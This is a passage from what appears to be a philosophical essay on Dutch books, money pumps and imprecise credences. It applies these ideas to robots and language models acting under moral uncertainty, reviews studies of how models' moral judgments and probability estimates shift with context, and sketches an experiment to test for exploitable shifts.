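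According to Hedden, an agent can be exploitable because of any of several faults, or without any fault, so we have to look for a fault in the attitudes themselves. Cyclic preferences may be irrational because you cannot have more reason to want A than B, B than C, and C than A. When an agent's moral credence shifts, we should ask whether its evidence supported its credence on each occasion.

### One budget for two communities

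A machine may also act for groups of people whose opinions really do differ. Suppose a robot serves a northern and a southern community and uses local opinion to decide what things are worth. It values a contract for insulin deliveries at £80 in the north and £20 in the south.

If each community has its own budget and the south owns the contract, a trader who buys it there for £20 and sells it in the north for £80 is an ordinary merchant. Neither community is worse off by its own standards, although they could have kept the £60 by trading directly with each other. But if the robot holds one contract and one budget for both communities, it sells the contract in the south for £20 and buys it back in the north for £80, which leaves the communities with the same contract and £60 less.

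The robot therefore acts on two sets of values, as two people might, but spends from one budget. The communities are not irrational to disagree, and the robot may be following each of them faithfully. The mistake is to use both sets of values to price trades made from the shared budget. The communities could agree on a single price for dealings with outsiders, such as £50, and the trader would then gain nothing from the round trip.

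### Distrusting one's future credences

Bas van Fraassen proposed a stricter link between an agent's credences at different times, known as the principle of reflection:

c(H | c_new(H) = r) = r

Under this rule, your credence in H now, supposing that it will later be r, should also be r. Delia breaks the rule because she expects that drink may make her too confident that kebabs are healthy. Supposing that she will be 90 per cent confident by 10pm, her credence now is only 0.7. The firefighting robot might likewise distrust the credence of 0.13 that it will have in the corridor, because it knows that the figure will result from a shortage of time.

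Such distrust seems sensible, but van Fraassen argued that breaking the rule leads to a sure loss. If so, either sensible people are irrational or Dutch books over time are a poor test of rationality. In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla denies that the loss is sure. Mahtani had reached the same conclusion by reinterpreting the words in Delia's bets, but Rescorla objects that people bet on particular claims, so what their words might have meant is irrelevant.

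Rescorla argues that the bookmaker would need infallible knowledge of Delia's credence at 10pm. The bookmaker first pays her 70p for a ticket worth £1 if kebabs are healthy. This sale is cancelled if her credence does not reach 0.9. A side bet pays her 16p if her credence reaches 0.9 and costs her 4p otherwise. If it reaches 0.9, the bookmaker sells the ticket back to her for 90p, so she loses 90 − 70 − 16 = 4p overall. Otherwise, she loses 4p on the side bet.

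But suppose Delia's credence reaches 0.9 and the bookmaker fails to notice. She never buys the ticket back, and if kebabs are unhealthy she is 86p ahead. Delia might not notice the change either, because people can be wrong about their own credences. Rescorla gives the example of a defence lawyer who thinks a client is guilty but has convinced himself that he doesn't think so.

Lewis's original book also assumes that the agent and the bookmaker both learn the truth about whether E has occurred. If both are wrong, the agent can sometimes profit. But Rescorla shows how to change the bets so that an agent that departs from conditionalization loses even then, provided the agent and the bookmaker become certain of the same thing. Under the same conditions, an agent with coherent credences that does conditionalize is safe, even if it violates the principle of reflection.

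Rescorla concedes that van Fraassen's Dutch book might work against an agent that could not conceive of being wrong about its own credences, but doubts that such agents exist. A robot that calculates its credences by a fixed rule and logs the results comes closer to being such an agent than a person does. But the trader doesn't need van Fraassen's book, because he can tell from the robot's circumstances when its credence will drop. The robot loses money by acting on the credences it forms in a hurry, and would be safer if it distrusted them enough to ignore them.

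### A range of credences

The evidence about moral theories may be too thin to support an exact credence in any of them. Some philosophers think that an agent with such thin evidence should have imprecise credences, which we can represent by a range, such as 0.1 to 0.8. Sarah Moss has developed a view on which such an agent acts by identifying with one precise credence in the range, and may identify with different ones at different times. This could justify a shift without new evidence, since the range would stay the same while the agent acted on different credences within it.

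Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational agents do not have imprecise credences. In his example, someone offers you two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. You care only about money, you know that both bets are coming, and your opinion of H will not change.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
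| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

If you had a precise credence in H, you would accept Bet A if it was below 0.6 and Bet B if it was above 0.4, so you would always accept at least one. If you acted on a credence of 0.8 for the first bet and 0.1 for the second, you would refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5. The rescue robot would also refuse both if H were theory A and it considered one bet in each emergency.

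Elga considers several rules that would prevent this and rejects them all. One rule is to always act on the midpoint of your range, which here is 0.45. But you would then value a $100 ticket at exactly $45, and imprecise credences were meant for cases where the evidence does not justify such exactness. Under another rule, refusing Bet A narrows your range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so you would accept Bet B. But under the same rule, choosing to wear a rain poncho would make you more confident that it will rain.

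You might instead plan to accept Bet B if you refuse Bet A. Elga replies that when you are offered Bet B, its possible payoffs are the same whether or not you refused Bet A. If you care only about money, your earlier refusal gives you no reason to accept Bet B.

That reply could also support Hedden's view. If the first refusal has no bearing on the second, both may be reasonable, and there is no further decision to criticise. Elga finds it implausible that a perfectly rational agent would refuse both bets, but gives no further argument for this. Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler also argues, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga has not established his case against imprecise credences.

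It is unclear whether the example applies to the kind of agent Moss describes. Elga assumes that you do not change your mind about H, and identifying with a different credence might count as changing your mind. But a trader can exploit such an agent either way. If it identifies with 0.8 and then with 0.1, it will buy a £1 ticket for 80p and sell it for 10p.

A more cautious agent might make a trade only if it looks favourable on every credence in its range. It would buy the ticket for 10p or less and sell it for 80p or more, so no trader could profit by selling it a ticket and buying it back. It would still refuse both of Elga's bets if offered them separately, but would accept them as a package. An agent with imprecise credences can therefore avoid sure losses if it does not shift between credences in its range, but it will miss some sure gains.

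### Faulty beliefs and faulty design

An agent is irrational if its credences fit badly with each other or with its evidence, even if it never meets a trader. Whether it is badly designed depends on how it compares with other machines that could do the same job in the same surroundings. The machine that deletes its records may have reasonable credences at every moment and still be badly designed for a place where others will exploit it.

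Whether the machine is badly designed depends partly on how much the deletions save. Suppose they save 5p per job, and each trader who turns up can take 47p. If a trader turns up on one job in ten, the average loss is 4.7p per job and the deletions are just worthwhile. But a trader who has made money will probably return, and at one job in five the average loss is 9.4p. So a designer should not assume that exploitation will stay as rare as it was when the machine was new.

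The remedies differ too. An irrational agent needs different credences or a different rule for changing them. A designer might protect a forgetful machine just by making it log its trades and refuse to reverse one at a loss unless it has recorded relevant new evidence. That precaution would not help the rescue robot in its two emergencies, where it gives up 7 units of value under each theory even though nobody is trying to exploit it.

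## What has been measured in language models

We could calculate the robots' losses because we knew the rule that set their credences. Nobody has written down such a rule for a language model, so researchers have to rely on its answers. Some have measured how a model's moral judgments change with context, and others have calculated what a trader could earn from its answers to factual questions. No published study appears to have combined the two by offering a model bets on moral theories, or paid swaps between morally different actions, in more than one context.

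### Moral judgments that change with the story

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule. In one dilemma, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. Sauter and Schirmer then added one of three kinds of detail. A consequentialist variation spells out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, an emotional one describes the victims' suffering, and a relational one replaces strangers with people close to the person choosing, such as family. Not every variation suited every dilemma, so there were 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational versions.

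Each model answered each version 60 times, with the question format and the order of the options varied, and the study recorded how often it chose to break the rule. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule. The added details made nearly all the models more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Consequentialist details had the largest average effect and relational ones the smallest. Models that kept the rule more firmly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the rest, and turning on reasoning modes made only a marginal difference.

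Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted in the same direction as the models, but relational details affected them most, by 12.2 points, and consequentialist details least, by 8.3. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did. One small model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, matched the human verdict in only 35 per cent of the dilemmas, yet for emotional details the sizes of its shifts correlated with the human ones at 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the verdict in 50 per cent, with a correlation of 0.20. With only 20 dilemmas, these correlations are imprecise, and one below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance.

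Finally, they tried to control the shifts in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded its internal activations on dilemmas with and without an added detail, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the detail had changed the answer more. Adding a multiple of this average to the activations made the model more sensitive to the detail. Subtracting enough of it removed the shift in new dilemmas, and subtracting more reversed it. The model's scores on general benchmarks fell by 1 to 3 points.

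A designer could use this method to make a model's judgments more stable, but it might reduce the influence of details that ought to matter. It also does not show whether the details changed the model's credences in moral theories or something else.

### From a changed judgment to a loss

A model's judgment can change while its moral credences stay the same. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 in utilitarianism and 0.5 in a rule-based theory. Killing the gang's leader has a choiceworthiness of 5 under utilitarianism and −6 under the rule-based theory, while refusing has a choiceworthiness of 0 under both. Killing therefore has an expected choiceworthiness of −0.5, and the model refuses. If the killing is also described as a way to "prevent greater loss of life", the model may infer that more lives are at stake and raise the utilitarian choiceworthiness to 7. The expected choiceworthiness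 of killing is then 0.5, so the model chooses to kill, with both credences still at 0.5.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, found that models' verdicts changed even when the moral theory was held fixed. They told three small models to answer as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists, and gave them three versions of each scenario. They then translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. The share of pairs that contradicted each other ranged from almost none to 78 per cent, depending on the theory and the scenario. A shift in credence between theories cannot explain these contradictions. But the versions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the contradictory answers may be reasonable responses to different questions.

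To exploit a changed judgment, a trader also needs the same two options in both contexts. Someone who would break a rule for their family but not for strangers has not reversed a preference, because the two choices have different results. The consequentialist and emotional variations come closer to meeting this condition, because Sauter and Schirmer tried to keep the outcomes the same and change only what the story emphasised. But they did not test morally irrelevant changes of wording, so we cannot tell how much of the shift in judgments any extra sentence would have caused.

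Randomness in a model's answers also makes it harder to tell how much of its exploitability comes from the change of context. Suppose a model breaks the rule 30 per cent of the time in the original story and 40 per cent with an added detail, and pays to swap to an action as often as it would choose that action. If a trader offered the rule-breaking action in the second context and then offered the other action back in the first, the model would accept both swaps with a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. If the trader made both offers in the original story, the probability would be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Three quarters of the trader's success would therefore come from the model's inconsistency within a single context.

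### Do models have stable moral rankings?

The study closest to a test of swaps is *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026). They asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. They presented every pair of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which produced 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all.

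In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more frequent choice in every pair. In the other 24, some of the choices formed a circle, as the job candidate's preferences did. An agent that gives each wrong a single score cannot produce such a circle, so averaging over moral theories with fixed credences does not describe these models well even within one context. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to follow the ranking at least 90 per cent of the time in every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

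Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, Grok ranked physical harm worst of the seven in one order and second from last in the other. A trader could try to exploit this kind of shift, because whoever asks the question chooses the order. But Wasson and colleagues offered the models no trades, so they did not test whether any model would pay to act on a ranking. They also had to run the models without reasoning, because they read each choice from the probabilities of the first word or symbol of the answer.

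The models looked much more consistent when the researchers averaged each model's choices over severity and order. Four of the five then had a complete ranking, and those four rankings were nearly identical. But a trader deals with the separate answers, so a model that looks consistent on average can still be exploitable.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models' scores for consistent ranking ranged from 0.857 to 1, where 1 means no cycles. But these scores average over the two positions in which each investment could appear, and most models strongly favoured one position when the investments were identical. Buchanan and Foster also found that adding a third, plainly worse investment often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Such a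 change alters the fee a trader could charge for a swap, even if the ranking stays the same.

Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, gave 39 models 161 rounds of five moral questions. The questions stayed the same, but the available combinations of answers changed each round, much as a shopper's options change with prices. Seven models were more consistent than 95 per cent of simulated random choosers facing the same options. Two would be expected to do so by luck alone, so some of the models probably had fairly stable preferences. But a trader could still exploit a model that is more consistent than a random chooser.

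### Two authors with different styles

Ordinary training may cause a language model's credence in the same claim to vary with context. A language model first learns to predict text, and Dragonevskiy (2026) proves in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that, on some collections of text, even a perfect predictor would assign the same claim different probabilities in different styles.

Suppose two authors each wrote half of the text. Ada always asserts that utilitarianism is right, and Ben always denies it. Ada writes formally 80 per cent of the time and Ben 20 per cent. If a passage is formal, the probability that Ada wrote it is

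(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A perfect predictor will therefore give a probability of 0.8 that a formal passage endorses utilitarianism and 0.2 that an informal one does. If we treat these probabilities as prices, a trader can charge the model 80p in a formal conversation for a ticket that pays £1 if utilitarianism is right, then buy the ticket back for 20p in an informal conversation. The trader makes 60p whether or not utilitarianism is right.

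In general, if each author uses their usual style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the model's two prices are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, and the trader earns the difference, ρ. Within either style, the prices for utilitarianism and its denial add up to £1, so a trader who stayed in one style would gain nothing. More data or a larger model would not remove this difference, because the model in the theorem already predicts the text perfectly, and training on prediction rewards the right probability in each style separately.

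The style of a passage is evidence about who wrote it, so one could object that the model has simply learned from that evidence. Dragonevskiy agrees that this is true of the original text. But once the model is in use, the person asking can choose any style, as the adversary could choose the robot's emergency, so the style is no longer evidence about the claim. The two prices should match only across wordings that the model's deployer has declared equivalent in meaning.

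This answer works for a system meant for finding out whether utilitarianism is right. The charge of incoherence is weaker against a pure predictor, because its 0.8 and 0.2 are probabilities of what will be written in two different passages. They can differ just as the share of people who hold a theory can differ between north and south. The loss arises when someone uses both probabilities as prices for bets on a single claim.

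### What a trader could take from factual answers

Dragonevskiy then looked for such gaps in small models, using claims about real places and people as well as invented objects. The first test looked for incoherence within a single format, and the author had decided in advance that a median guaranteed profit below 0.05 would be negligible. All the models came in below that. A later comparison of a Russian yes-or-no format with an English true-or-false format found larger gaps:

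| Model | Median profit within a format | Mean profit across formats | Claims with a cross-format profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

Each of these profits is half the gap between the two prices, because profit is measured per unit of total stake and the stake is split between a ticket bought and a ticket sold. A profit of 0.151 means the smallest model's prices for a £1 ticket differed by about 30p on average. The firefighting robot's gap of 47p would be a profit of 0.235.

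The 7-billion-parameter model did worse than the 3-billion one, so size alone did not eliminate the gap. Its incoherence was concentrated in comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, where its knowledge was weak, while it was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities. If uncertainty is the cause, the gaps could also be large for moral theories, but nobody has tested this.

Some apparent incoherence came from the measurement. In an early run, one answer letter was also the first symbol of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the results. A numbered-choice format gave answers that barely matched those from the other two formats, so the cross-format comparison excludes it.

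### Training the gap away

Dragonevskiy next fine-tuned the 1.5-billion model to answer factual questions while trying to make its prices agree across formats. Models trained only on the answers had a mean cross-format profit of 0.116. With an added calibration term, which penalises a model for putting its credence far from the truth on claims with known answers, the profit was 0.137. Adding both that term and a penalty based on what the best trader could earn reduced it to 0.041. Models trained with both additions were 85 per cent accurate on new facts, compared with 83 per cent for those trained only on the answers. The reduction in profit therefore came from the trading penalty.

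The calibration term was still necessary. In an earlier experiment that used the trading penalty without it, two of the four runs produced credences that were coherent but tracked the truth less well. Probing revealed two ways this could happen. A model could give every claim a credence of 0.5, or it could become nearly certain of its answers, right or wrong. No trader can guarantee a profit from either, because the credences in a claim and its denial still add up to 1.

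The untrained 7-billion-parameter model had a similar problem. It was nearly certain about most claims, including those about invented objects, scoring close to 1 on a scale where 0 is a coin flip and 1 is complete certainty. Some of its near-perfect coherence within a format therefore came only from this confidence. Likewise, our trader could not exploit a model that was certain of utilitarianism in every context, but that model would lack the moral uncertainty that its credences were supposed to represent.

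The same training is hard to apply to moral theories because the calibration term needs claims whose truth is known, and people don't agree on whether theories such as utilitarianism and deontology are true. A designer could penalise the model for giving different prices to different wordings of the same claim, but would need some other way to stop it from becoming certain of one theory or splitting its credence evenly among them all.

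### Larger models

Larger models can also be open to Dutch books on factual questions. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They asked for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a stock's return the next day falling within a certain range, and asked each question in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee from each model's answers. This profit ranged from about 0.2p per £1 staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20p for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.005p.

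Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B much less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. One remark was that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent. Another, which had one of the largest effects, was that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70 per cent. If a model moves towards 70 per cent when asked about an event and again when asked about its opposite, the two probabilities will sum to more than 1. The trader can then profit even if the remark is the same each time. Such remarks can therefore make a model incoherent within a single context, and may also cause its probabilities to shift between contexts.

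When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once, the trader's profit almost disappeared. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect in three models asked about future political, economic and social events. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, most sets of answers allowed a Dutch book. Within a single conversation, only 10 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's sets did, and 1 of 30 for Gemma-4-31B. These models seem able to keep their probabilities consistent when their earlier answers are in the context, so a trader would do better to open a new conversation for each bet.

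Results on how well language models update on evidence have improved quickly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models broke several rules of probability less often than smaller ones, but did not update more consistently on abstract claims. Filbry and colleagues later tested newer models on an invented science in which they had to identify a protein from a series of experiments. The models received the starting probabilities and the chance of every result, so each step had a correct answer. They updated badly without reasoning, but when allowed to reason, the best came close to the correct answer throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro could also handle a harder version once it could write and run code.

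A model that can conditionalize in this way may still shift its moral credences without evidence. In the protein task, it received the prior and the likelihoods, but for a moral question it would have to supply both itself. It would also have to recognise that a user's mood or choice of words is not evidence about which moral theory is right.

Money pumps have received less attention. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) describes work by Alina Chadwick and colleagues that constructs Dutch books and money pumps against language models with incoherent probabilities and cyclic preferences. Andrews also reports evidence that models obey the axioms of rational choice more closely when they reason more before answering. More reasoning might therefore protect them from exploitation, but in Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas reasoning barely reduced the effect of context.

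### Do language models have credences?

A trader can profit from a model's stated prices whether or not they express credences, but whether the model is irrational depends on whether they do. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, from being arational, like a toaster, to which standards of rationality do not apply.

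They argue that a belief, unlike a daydream, is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are more like daydreams in this respect, because they succeed if they help predict the text, even if the text is false. This would be so even if the model had built up a detailed picture of the world, since that picture would still serve to predict text.

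Further training can change this. If people reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states acquire the function of being true, and Hofweber and colleagues think those states can then be beliefs. They propose measuring the strength of those beliefs by the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. On this view, the predictor in the two-author theorem is not irrational, but a chatbot with the same two prices might be.

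The case that language models have credences is weaker for moral theories than for capital cities. People who rate a model's answers can check the capital of France, but they may reward an answer about utilitarianism for being balanced or agreeable. A model trained on these ratings might have credences about geography but only a practised way of talking about ethics. Testing for incoherence also risks circularity, since many philosophers think an agent needs some minimum of coherence to have beliefs at all. A very incoherent set of moral answers might therefore show that the model has no moral credences to exploit.

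*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether models' decisions match their stated beliefs, and whether those beliefs stay the same when the task is framed differently. It also notes that an agent could report its beliefs truthfully even if they did not form a valid set of probabilities. For moral credences, the equivalent test would be whether a model that says it is 60 per cent confident in utilitarianism prices tickets and chooses actions accordingly.

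### An experiment on moral credences

Szabo and Modgil's framework gives each theory a single starting credence, strictly between 0 and 1. An experiment could test whether a language model behaves as if it had such credences, and whether it loses money when the context changes.

The experimenter would define two theories precisely and add a third option, that neither is right. The model would trade £1 tickets on all three options, with instructions to care only about its final balance and to suppose that a reliable judge will settle the tickets at the end. Some tickets would be on the roll of a fair die. If the price of a ticket on an even number also changed with the context, the fault would lie in how the model handles bets rather than in its moral credences.

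A coin toss would determine which of two contexts the model gets, such as a calm request or a rushed one. The model would know this, so the context could not be evidence about morality. Before the toss, the model would give its price for an ordinary ticket on utilitarianism and for one that is cancelled unless the request is rushed. If both prices are 50p but the model sells for 20p once the request is rushed, someone using Lewis's method can take 15p from it whichever way the coin lands. In a separate condition, the model would receive relevant evidence, such as the opinion of someone it had already described as a reliable moral adviser, and its prices ought to change.

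The experimenter would have to commit to each trade in advance. Suppose a model's prices vary randomly around 50p with a standard deviation of 5p, and context has no effect. Two prices will still differ by 5.6p on average, so anyone who waits to see both before deciding which way to trade will always seem to have found a profit. One set of conversations could show which context tends to have the higher price, and a fresh set could test whether the trader earns anything by relying on that. The possible results would have different explanations:

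| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Prices vary as much within a context as between contexts | Random answers |
| Prices move only after relevant evidence, and match the earlier conditional prices | Learning |
| Prices move with the coin-tossed context, but the earlier conditional prices did not anticipate it | An exploitable shift |
| Prices never move, even after relevant evidence | Empty coherence |

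A second part would test actions. The model would see the rescue robot's two emergencies, with the value of each option under theories A and B, and choose between P and Q in one context and between P′ and Q′ in the other. If it picked P and Q′, it would give up 7 units of value under each theory, with no trader involved. The experimenter would then repeat the test after telling the model to give each theory a credence of 0.5. A model that still picked P and Q′ would be miscalculating or ignoring the instruction, so a shift in credence would not be needed to explain its first choices.

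Both parts should be run three ways: in a single conversation, in separate conversations, and in separate conversations where the model can read a log of its earlier prices and choices. The results on factual questions suggest that the losses will be largest in separate conversations without the log. If the log removed most of the losses, designers could use one to protect a model without changing how it weighs moral theories.
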